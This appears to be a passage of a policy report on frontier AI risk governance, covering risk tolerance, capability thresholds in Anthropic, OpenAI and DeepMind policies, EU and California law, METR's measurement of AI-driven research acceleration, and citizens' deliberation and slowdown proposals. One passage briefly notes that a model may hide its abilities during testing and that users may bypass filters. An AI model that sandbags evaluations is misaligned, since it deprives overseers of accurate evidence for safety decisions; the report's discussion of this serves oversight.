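All three risks also involve normative ambiguity, because better estimates wouldn't settle how much danger people should accept for AI's benefits. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring survey, 57.5% of experts but 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Even people who agreed about the benefits could disagree about how much risk to accept. A patient with an incurable disease might accept a higher risk of catastrophe in return for faster medical research, while a healthy parent of young children might prefer to wait. Slower development could reduce that risk, but the patient might die before researchers found a treatment.

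People also disagree about who may impose a risk on others, and this can greatly affect how much risk is acceptable. The Dutch flood committee's limits on an individual's annual chance of death range from 1 in 100 for mountain climbing to 1 in a million for an unwanted factory. If AI progress is slow, the median expert sees a 0.08% chance by 2030 of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity. An average person's chance of dying in it is at least 0.0008 × 0.1, or 1 in 12,500, which is about 16 in a million per year over five years. If progress is rapid, the figure is about 200 in a million a year.

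Both figures are far above the committee's strictest limit and far below its loosest. Whether the risk is tolerable therefore depends less on which forecast is right than on whether people have chosen the risk and benefit from it. Many people use AI and benefit from it, but that does not mean they consent to a small chance of catastrophe, and people who never use AI face the same danger. The specialists in the 2025 Delphi survey saw users and the wider public as most vulnerable to AI risks, and developers and governments as most responsible for reducing them. Fry (2025) argues in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* that regulators' risk categories already contain judgements about "whose interests matter the most" and can leave out marginalised groups.

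The hardest of these disputes may be over how much people who don't exist yet should count. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that a war that killed everyone would be far worse than one that killed 99% of people, because survivors could rebuild and have descendants for millions of years. Someone who agrees may find even the sceptics' 0.12% chance of an existential catastrophe intolerable, while someone who counts only people alive today might accept it if AI is likely to cure enough diseases.

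## Capability thresholds in AI safety policy

AI companies have to decide whether to release each new model, and with what protections, before these disputes are settled. Most leading developers use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger predetermined safeguards or a halt when a model reaches them. Lawmakers in the EU and California now expect the largest developers to have such rules.

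### From threat model to safeguard

A capability threshold starts from a threat model, an account of how an AI model could lead to harm. For biological weapons, a developer might reason that many people who want to make a dangerous virus lack the skill, and that few experts would help them. The dangerous capability would then be the AI model's ability to give a person with basic training the help that most experts would refuse.

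Nobody can test this ability directly, so the developer chooses substitute tests, such as an exam on laboratory problems or a trial in which novices do harmless work, and decides in advance which result will count as a warning. If a model reaches that result, the developer adds safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests and tighter security against theft of the model.

Any of these steps can go wrong. The test may measure book knowledge when the real obstacle is laboratory skill. A model may hide its abilities during the test, and users may bypass the filters.

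Anthropic published the first AI safety policy based on capability thresholds in 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research centre GovAI, the company listed the protections it would need at each level of ability and committed to pausing if it couldn't put them in place in time. Anthropic weakened that commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. It now separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it can't promise to follow the industry recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

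### Ability, risk and computing power

Regulators and companies use two other kinds of threshold. A risk threshold is a stated limit on the probability and severity of harm, like the Dutch limit line for chemical plants. A compute threshold is a limit on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

Compute thresholds are the easiest to apply, since a developer can estimate the number of operations before training begins. A common estimate is six times the number of adjustable values in the model times the number of words or word fragments in the training data. A model with 100 billion such values and 15 trillion fragments takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. This is just below the 10²⁵ operations above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk". Another two trillion fragments would put the model above the threshold, although the extra text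 would hardly make it more dangerous. A better training method can also produce a stronger model with fewer operations. A law can therefore reasonably use compute to decide which developers it covers, but compute is a poor measure of whether a model is safe.

Capability thresholds fall between compute thresholds and risk thresholds. They indicate danger more directly than the amount of compute used in training, and a developer can apply them without estimating how likely an attack is.

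### What the companies and laws require

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. The table compares its main thresholds with those in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025.

| Company | Biological and chemical weapons | AI research |
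|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Lower: significant help for people with basic technical training. Higher: a substitute for the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons | The models could replace all the company's researchers, or AI progress doubles |
| OpenAI | Lower: meaningful help for novices in making known threats. Higher: enabling experts to develop highly dangerous new ones | Lower: the equivalent of a capable engineer assisting every researcher. Higher: full automation, or progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months |
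| Google DeepMind | Help for people with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale | Progress substantially faster than in the past, or full automation of a research team's work |

The companies set different thresholds for AI research. Anthropic would reach its threshold if the pace of research doubled, but OpenAI's is much higher. None of them states a probability of harm that it would accept. Google DeepMind comes closest, because its threshold for weapons refers to expected harm, but it gives no figure.

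The two sets of legal rules leave most of these choices to the developer. Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, companies that sign must define measurable tiers of risk, based at least partly on what their models can do, and include one tier that the model hasn't reached. They must also explain how they decide whether a risk is acceptable. Signing is voluntary and is one way to show compliance with the AI Act.

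California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that describes their thresholds. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. This definition sets a minimum severity but no numerical probability. As Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a company can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, though it is unclear what would count as a violation. A company with a vaguer framework is therefore less likely to be fined.

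### One test score, two verdicts

Rules based on capability thresholds can be criticized for treating an ambiguous risk as if it were calculable. A threshold marks where danger begins, but experts still disagree about how the harm would occur. The developer then decides how much of the remaining danger is tolerable, which is a question of values.

Anthropic's definition of its higher biology threshold depends on a disputed threat model. It refers to the scarce human expertise that is "currently the primary barrier" to developing novel weapons. A specialist who thinks the main barrier is getting materials, or testing a weapon without being caught, would want a different threshold and different tests.

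Under the same policy, Anthropic makes the tolerability judgement itself. Every three to six months it publishes a risk report explaining whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The board and a separate trust must also approve it if the company relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger other developers already create. Outside reviewers can publish their disagreement but have no veto. In the IRGC process, by contrast, a dispute over values calls for a discussion among the people affected.

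A risk threshold would make the tolerated level of risk explicit, but it would not settle the dispute about facts. Suppose a regulator allows a model only if it adds no more than 1 in 10,000 to the annual chance of an engineered pandemic. The model scores 70 out of 100 on a test of laboratory skills. Two experts agree that 20 groups a year will attempt an attack, and that each would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without AI. The chance of a successful attack without AI is then about 20 × 0.00001, or 2 in 10,000 a year.

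They disagree about what a score of 70 means. One thinks a model with this score makes each group 1.4 times as likely to succeed, and the other thinks 2.6 times. Both figures are plausible, because the first is close to the central estimate in the laboratory trial with novices and the second is close to the top of its range.

| | First expert | Second expert |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on each group's chance of success | × 1.4 | × 2.6 |
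| Added annual chance of a pandemic | 0.0002 × 0.4 = 0.8 in 10,000 | 0.0002 × 1.6 = 3.2 in 10,000 |
| Limit | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Verdict | Allow | Refuse |

The verdict also depends on figures that nobody can measure well. If only five groups a year attempted an attack, the second expert would allow the model too. If the regulator had chosen a limit of 1 in 20,000, both experts would refuse the model.

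Replacing the risk threshold with a capability threshold doesn't remove the disagreement. Suppose both experts think the added danger rises in proportion to the score. The limit corresponds to an effect of 1.5 times, so the first expert would set the trigger at a score of 87.5 and the second at about 22. A company that announces a trigger of 80 has roughly adopted the first expert's view, but readers of its policy see only the number.

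### Triggers for precaution

Renn and Klinke warned that ranking risks by their estimated size fails when people know too little to estimate it. Defenders of capability thresholds argue that thresholds avoid this problem because they don't require an estimate. A company can decide that a model able to guide a novice through making a pathogen needs strong protections, whether the chance of an attack is 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. The threshold then works like the precautionary principle, because the developer acts before there is proof of harm.

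Companies have sometimes applied the protections tied to a capability threshold without determining that a model had crossed it. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold.

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, objects in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* to treating AI as a roll of the dice with "some fixed, random probability of disaster". The size of the risk depends partly on how developers train, test and protect their models, so a rule that makes them do these things well may be more useful than an accurate forecast. This is a good reason to act without an agreed probability, but a weaker one for leaving the developer in charge, since someone still has to judge whether the protections are good enough.

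Two judgements from November 2026 show how well the precautionary reading holds up.

### A threshold met on expectation

Anthropic considers its AI research threshold met if its models could replace its whole research staff at no more than about five times the cost, or if there is "dramatic acceleration". The second condition requires the company to "observe or expect" progress at twice the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to the work. It must also be plausible that automation is responsible for a substantial part of the doubling and that the trend will lead to further acceleration.

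Doubling the rate of progress here means making two years of progress in one. If developers normally made their training nine times more effective in a year, through more computing power and better methods, doubling that rate would make it 81 times more effective in a year.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR, an independent evaluator that read the private version, calculated from one of the company's indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast.

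On 5 November, after 11 weeks of work at Anthropic, METR published its own assessment that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that progress was 1.9 times as fast on an index that combines many benchmarks, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

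The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR leaves two explanations open. Anthropic's older models may have scored too low on the index, which would exaggerate the later gains, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks, which would make Anthropic's models look worse than they are.

The cause matters as well as the speed, because the threshold concerns automation. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the evaluators were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. But METR also thinks other factors contributed in late 2025. Epoch AI, a research group, found acceleration on three of four measures of AI ability and linked it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. A single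 improvement in technique could raise the rate for a while without the self-reinforcing growth that worries Anthropic.

Outsiders have little chance of settling this. METR's evaluators state in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, because it might help other developers move faster. They add that much of this evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations", and that both they and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it. This is close to what Renn called interpretative ambiguity, since people who had seen the same results could still interpret them differently.

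Five days later, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones.

This partly supports the defenders' reply. With an estimate of 1.9 and a range from 1.5 to 2.8, nobody could show that the rate had passed 2. Because the rule covers expected progress, Anthropic could act without waiting for a more precise measurement.

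But Anthropic could have used the same words in August, when it already considered a factor above two plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold appeared to have been crossed before Anthropic said so. At that point the company had told investors only that it might meet the threshold soon. Even a threshold meant to be precautionary can be declared crossed late if the company that has to respond also decides when it has been reached.

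Cotra also shows how much the choice of measure matters. AI progress comes from better methods and more computing power, so doubling the overall pace through methods alone would require them to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes experiments as well as labour. In a simple model that gives the two equal importance, researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. Cotra raises this to about ten because the easiest discoveries are made first. AI would therefore cross a threshold of doubled productivity per researcher long before one of doubled progress. The estimate is rough, but it is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic employees have informally reported.

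Even well-informed forecasters had expected a smaller speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. This further supports a trigger based on expectations, as long as somebody checks whose expectations are used.

Meeting the threshold does not by itself stop development. Anthropic's plans at this level include ambitious security research, complete records of its critical AI development work, and tests of its own protections. It must also have an outside expert review any heavily redacted risk report that covers such models. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it commits to delaying development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In the IRGC's terms, the monitoring is part of a precaution-based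 strategy, but Anthropic's use of containment and small steps depends partly on what other companies do.

### A threshold not yet met

In the same month, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher biology threshold, which covers novel weapons. It had already treated an earlier model as having reached the lower threshold.

To cross the higher threshold, a model must let a well-funded team do what would otherwise require one of the world's few hundred leading specialists. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, trying to build a weapon at least as destructive as COVID-19. Anthropic compares this with what the team could do in a world that has only the AI models of 2023.

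Judging whether a model could replace a specialist on a team developing a weapon doesn't require estimating how many such teams exist or how likely they are to attack. To that extent, defenders of capability thresholds are right that they avoid the worst guesses. But no one can test this directly by asking a team to develop a new weapon with the model's help. Evaluators have to infer the answer from safer tasks, and two biologists who agree on every test result may still reach different conclusions.

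The threshold is also less precautionary than the one for AI research. As worded, it depends on what a model can do, not on what the company expects. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's judgement in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. Without that warning, the company may not learn that a model has crossed the threshold until after releasing it.

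Misjudging whether a model has reached the higher threshold may do limited harm, because Anthropic already applies strong protections at the lower one. At the higher threshold, it plans to apply protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses, and to advise governments on detecting the most worrying threats. Applying the wider protections early would also do some harm, because filters that cover more of biology block more legitimate researchers. A precautionary approach would weigh this harm against the damage a COVID-sized attack could do, and would probably accept many false alarms.

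Anthropic revised this threshold in May 2026, and the contents list of its August *Risk Report* (2026) shows that it had also changed the threshold for AI research. Revision is sensible when knowledge is improving, and the company publishes each version with the changes marked. But revision also lets a developer change a threshold while its models are approaching it. An outsider would need to know the reasons for a change, as well as its wording, to tell whether the company had learned something or relaxed its standard.

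### Who states a tolerance

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. Many described unacceptable outcomes with words such as "severe" without giving a measurable condition.

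A company that doesn't state its risk tolerance still has one, which it reveals through the protections it chooses. Outsiders find it hard to challenge an unstated tolerance or to notice when it loosens. Several companies also measured their risk against their competitors'. If each accepts a little more danger because the others have, standards can fall across the industry without any company appearing to lower its own.

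Most companies scored near zero on searching for unidentified risks. This matters for the precautionary reading because a threshold can only be triggered by a danger someone has already listed. Stirling's "ignorance" cell therefore remains largely uncovered.

The scores warrant some caution because Stelling and colleagues work for SaferAI, a group that campaigns for stricter risk management, and they assess written commitments rather than what companies do. Their review also predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite. Still, a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so impossible demands can't fully explain the low scores.

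In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed a way to connect risk thresholds and capability thresholds. A company would first set a risk threshold, for example that a model must not raise the chance of criminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. It would use this limit to set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on those to make decisions. They recommended this order because risk thresholds have a clearer justification but are much harder to evaluate reliably. They also thought that regulators, rather than companies, were the most legitimate bodies to set the limits.

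In the pandemic example, their method would have required both experts to show how they got from the limit to the score, but it would not have determined whether the regulator should set the trigger at 22 or 87.5. The regulator could then fund research on how AI affects novices, or follow the maxmin rule and choose 22. An obvious drawback of the lower trigger is that it might cover models already in wide use.

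Stelling and colleagues favour a stricter version that pairs each warning level with a measurable standard for the protections. If a model reached the warning level and its filters failed the standard, the company would have to pause. This would reduce the developer's discretion, but showing that a standard kept the risk within the limit would still require a disputed model of the harm.

In April 2026, Ziosi and colleagues still listed setting risk criteria and deciding what is acceptable among the stages with open problems. Under the standards they draw on, organisations should choose their criteria at the planning stage, before they analyse any particular risk. A safety goal doesn't have to use probabilities. For example, Ziosi and colleagues give the goal that no single failure should cause loss of life. An engineer can check a machine against such a goal by going through its parts, but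 the goal is much harder to apply to a general-purpose model, whose abilities depend on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it. Ziosi and colleagues set out research questions and leave the solutions to others.

### Reactors and aircraft

Nuclear and aviation regulators state numerical targets. American and European authorities require that any single failure that could destroy an airliner be less likely than about one in a billion per flight hour. They derived this figure from accident records showing about one serious accident per million hours, with roughly a tenth due to failures in the aircraft's systems. They therefore aimed for no more than one accident from such failures in ten million hours, and divided that allowance among an assumed 100 or so ways for an aircraft's systems to fail catastrophically.

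The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1986 safety goals hold that a reactor accident should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of prompt death from all other accidents. Its staff also use a target of one damaged reactor core in 10,000 years of operation. Engineers, like AI evaluators, must estimate risk with models, but engineers can check theirs against operating experience. Counting only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the three reactors at Fukushima, the world's power reactors have had five cases of severe core damage in about 20,000 reactor-years, or about one in every 4,000. The reactors differ in design and most were never subject to the American target, but the record is long enough to show that an estimate of one in a million reactor-years would be far too optimistic for the fleet as a whole.

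Frontier AI has too short a record to estimate the annual chance of a catastrophe. ChatGPT appeared four years ago, and no AI catastrophe has followed. If the annual chance of one were 1 in 100, the probability of four years without one would be about 96%. If it were 1 in 10,000, the probability would be 99.96%. Four years without a catastrophe are therefore hardly evidence for one estimate over the other, and the earlier years are less relevant because the models of late 2026 are very different from those of 2022.

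The nuclear regulator also had more time to consult. It held workshops on its goals in 1981, published a proposal the next year, tried the goals out and adopted a final version in 1986. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

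## Public deliberation at the speed of AI development

Disagreements about how much danger from frontier AI to accept are partly about values. The IRGC framework prescribes its broadest procedure, public deliberation, for such disputes. Citizens need time to hear evidence, question experts and argue with each other. Developers keep releasing models in the meantime, so a citizens' panel may finish its advice on one generation of AI after the next has replaced it.

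The IRGC also counts slowness as a failure, and warns of time pressure, indecision and "paralysis by analysis". Its concept note (IRGC, 2008) lists 23 common deficits in risk governance, including poor responses to early warnings and trouble reconciling short and long time horizons. It illustrates both with asbestos, where action came late and compensation costs lay far in the future. The list also includes poor stakeholder involvement, which the IRGC thinks multiplied the problems during Toronto's SARS outbreak. An agency can therefore fail by consulting too little or for too long, and the list includes no rule for when to stop consulting.

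### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that governments face a dilemma over any new technology. While it is new, they can change it easily, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what to change. By the time the effects are clear, companies have built factories, customers depend on the product, and change is slow and expensive. IRGC notes that the period of not knowing enough lasted more than forty years for the gases that damaged the ozone layer.

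Collingridge doubted that better forecasts would help much. He advised governments to prefer technologies that they could easily correct or abandon, and to look hard for mistakes while they were still easy to fix.

Parts of frontier AI meet that standard. If a model runs on a company's own servers, the company can withdraw it in an afternoon, although customers who have built their business on it will object. But nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded, so the period that is neither too early nor too late for public deliberation may be the few weeks between the end of training and release.

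### Panels, laws and models

The table compares some recent durations. The European panel gives an idea of how fast such a body can work, although it was not about AI. About 150 people took part, according to AiSeek's *Citizens' panel delivers 23 recommendations on democratic resilience* (2026).

| Process | Dates | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| GM Nation?, first workshops to end of debate | November 2002 – July 2003 | 8 months |
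| Engaged California on AI, launch to report | May – October 2026 | 5 months |
| European Citizens' Panel on Democratic Resilience | Ended November 2026 | 3 months |
| EU AI Act, proposal to entry into force | April 2021 – August 2024 | 39 months |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, drafting | September 2024 – July 2025 | 9 months |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5 | May – November 2025 | 6 months |
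| OpenAI, GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | August – November 2025 | 3 months |

A citizens' panel takes about as long as the time between two AI model releases. Legislation takes much longer, so it accounts for more of the delay that critics blame on public deliberation. If the EU had held a five-month consultation before proposing the AI Act, the whole process would have taken about an eighth longer.

Public deliberation may fall further behind AI development. Micah Carroll, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in July 2026 that, at the current pace, new models would significantly raise the consequences of misuse "every couple of weeks". At that rate, several such models would be released before even a fast panel finished its work.

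### What the public has discussed so far

The newest large exercise is in California. *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (California Governor's Office, 2026) describes a plan in which any resident could first describe their experience of AI at work and suggest what the government should do. The organisers would then select a smaller group, reflecting the state's workforce, to discuss these ideas in live forums. Engaged California's *What we heard* reports a total of more than 2,700 participants.

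*Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists the three themes with the most support: holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how people can use AI safely. The state expects the recommendations to guide policy, but it is too early to see an effect. The themes are so broad that almost any AI law would fit them, including several California had already passed.

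In November 2025, 503 people from India and the United States discussed AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user. Meta organised the event with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and companies including Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal, according to its *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*. Participants were happy for agents to do repetitive, low-risk work. They were wary of medical and financial tasks, but less so if the user had to give final approval. The guiding questions covered how people should use agents and where they saw the most value in them, but not whether companies should build more capable agents or how quickly.

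A month earlier, the same laboratory had held a deliberative poll, in which organisers survey a sample of people before and after they study and discuss a subject. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. The control groups make this design stronger than California's because they help show whether the discussion or something in the news changed opinions. The subject was a Colorado law on algorithms that help decide who gets a job, a home or medical care, and it did not cover generative AI.

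Taiwan has shown that deliberation on AI can be quick. In March 2024, about 450 randomly chosen people met online for a day to discuss how to deal with AI-generated fraud and false information. That July, the legislature passed an anti-fraud law that required online platforms to verify their advertisers. But almost everyone opposes fraud, so these citizens had an easier task than a panel deciding how much catastrophic risk to accept would have.

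Company exercises have had smaller effects. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit group, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results and later added one of the principles, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for its commercial model Claude 3. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) analyses a forum on generative AI that Meta held at about the same time.

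These exercises show that ordinary people can discuss AI usefully at short notice. But their main findings concern work, product design and fraud, and a government can learn little from them about what chance of catastrophe the public would accept in return for AI's benefits.

### Agreeing on rules in advance

One response is to hold the debate in advance. Citizens would agree on conditional rules, and officials would apply them later without reopening the argument. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, recommends rules of this kind for government bodies, under which certain abilities, incidents or signs of misuse would automatically trigger tighter access controls, an independent review or a suspension. Capability thresholds work the same way, except that companies choose them.

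Suppose a citizens' panel decides in spring that, once AI doubles the pace of AI research, companies must wait three months before using each new model in their own research. In autumn, officials would only have to find out whether the pace had doubled.

Citizens might not be able to settle these questions in advance. METR's range for Anthropic included rates both below and above double, so people who disagree about values could end up arguing about the measurement instead. Citizens would also have to imagine abilities that no model has yet, much as people debating nanotechnology in 2006 would have had to imagine artificial organs. A panel can partly avoid this by discussing trade-offs instead of technology, for example how long a delay to new medicines it would accept to halve the chance of an engineered pandemic. Its answer would stay relevant whatever the next model could do. But specialists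 would then have to translate that answer into test scores, which would give them back much of the power to decide.

### Scheduled reviews

Planned adaptive regulation sets review dates and funds research so that regulators can correct a rule if its first version is partly wrong. IRGC's *Guidelines for Emerging Risk Governance* (2015) make review the last of five steps for dealing with unfamiliar risks. One of their examples is the adaptive licensing of medicines, in which a regulator approves a drug for a small group of patients and extends the approval as results come in. An AI regulator could similarly let a developer offer a new model to a few vetted customers before releasing it more widely.

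The usual review periods are too long for AI. American law requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its main air quality standards every five years, and the agency has often missed the deadline. On the same cycle, a chatbot rule adopted when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 would not be due for review until November 2027. Xavier suggests quarterly or half-yearly reviews that cover incidents, near misses and new models.

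Quarterly reviews may be too frequent for research and public consultation to keep up. The laboratory trial with novices was quick by scientific standards, but by the time its results appeared, stronger models had overtaken the ones it tested. The public could not take part every quarter if each consultation takes as long as California's. An agency could have specialists update the tests each quarter and a citizens' panel reconsider the aims every year or two.

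A timetable for reviewing rules doesn't help if the first mistake is irreversible. A lenient rule on AI-assisted fraud will cost people money until the review, when the agency can tighten it, but a lenient rule on AI help with biological weapons might lead to a pandemic before then. The second half of Collingridge's dilemma also applies, because companies will invest based on the first rule and resist a stricter one.

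### Slowing development

The alternative is to slow AI down until regulators and the public can keep up. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The employees wanted governments to have the option of a slowdown because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

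In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz counted 1,224 signers of the letter, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By one estimate, the signers included about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's.

In November Amodei went further and outlined a law. Developers would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit to outside testing and admit independent evaluators. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the technology has great benefits.

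Anthropic had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei calling this delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports a median estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. A short citizen jury takes about that long. If the proposed waiting period began in January 2027 and covered every improvement to a model, the group expects it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office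 work by three and a half to five months.

These figures are very uncertain, and they come from a group that wants a much longer slowdown. The group would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an agreement with China. Even so, the figures suggest that the waiting period would gain enough time for one or two citizens' panels, but far too little for a law that takes as long as the AI Act did.

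Critics suspect the companies' motives. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, quote his argument that audits and assessments are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and small companies can't. They add that safety advocates worry about small models, which anyone can download and strip of their protections. Noah (2026), writing from the other side of politics in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants regulation but would not leave its design to Anthropic and OpenAI.

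Sacks has a point about audits, which could burden small firms if legislators define "frontier" loosely. His argument is weaker against the waiting period, which would mainly affect the few companies with the strongest models and give their rivals time to catch up. A company can also profit from a justified rule. The charge of capture is therefore a reason to have someone other than the companies write the details, but it does not show that AI development is safe enough to continue at full speed.

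In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) propose that a global citizens' assembly, independent of both companies and governments, decide how fast frontier AI should advance. They compare the race to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but each can catch a hare alone. Every hunter prefers the stag and leaves only for fear that someone else will. Companies and countries, they argue, would likewise slow down if they could trust their rivals to do so. Evaluators can't provide that trust when the companies engage them and set the thresholds they apply.

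Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses a less hopeful comparison, the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by racing whatever the others do. Reassurance is then not enough, and somebody has to enforce the agreement. The right comparison depends on whether any company or government leading the race would rather win alone than share a slowdown. If even one would, governments would have to back an assembly's decision with inspectors and penalties.

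### Who gains from delay

A government that waits for consensus on AI is in effect deciding to let development continue, since developers in the United States and the EU generally don't need a permit to train a model. CIP's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* says companies are already releasing agents while people still debate how much freedom to give them, so decisions are "de facto being made". Consensus may also never come, as eight weeks of argument between experts concerned about AI and sceptics barely changed either group's forecasts.

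The effect of delay depends on who needs permission. During the EU's moratorium on genetically modified crops, indecision stopped new ones from being planted because companies needed approval first. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who favours stopping the race to superintelligence, compares it to a bridge that he argues the authorities would close at once if engineers disagreed about whether its chance of collapsing was small or large. In its 2015 guidelines, IRGC lists "doing nothing" as one of six ways to manage an emerging risk. A government that had to choose this option openly would at least have to give its reasons.

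Haste creates a different problem, because a government that must act within weeks can consult only the people already involved, who on AI are mostly the companies. Axios reports that Altman said OpenAI helped shape the wording of the employees' letter, and in September the leading developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. The companies also hold most of the evidence. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who signed the letter, wrote that democratic decisions are impossible if the public and policymakers lack the information to make them. Rules written in a hurry can last for years, and groups that were absent at the start then have to argue against an established system.

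Legislators could combine speed with wider consent by passing a short waiting period with an expiry date and holding a citizens' panel before it ends. But developers who dislike the rule could simply wait for it to lapse. If the rule stayed in force until the panel reported, developers would have a reason to want a quick result, but people who want AI to stop would gain by prolonging the discussion.
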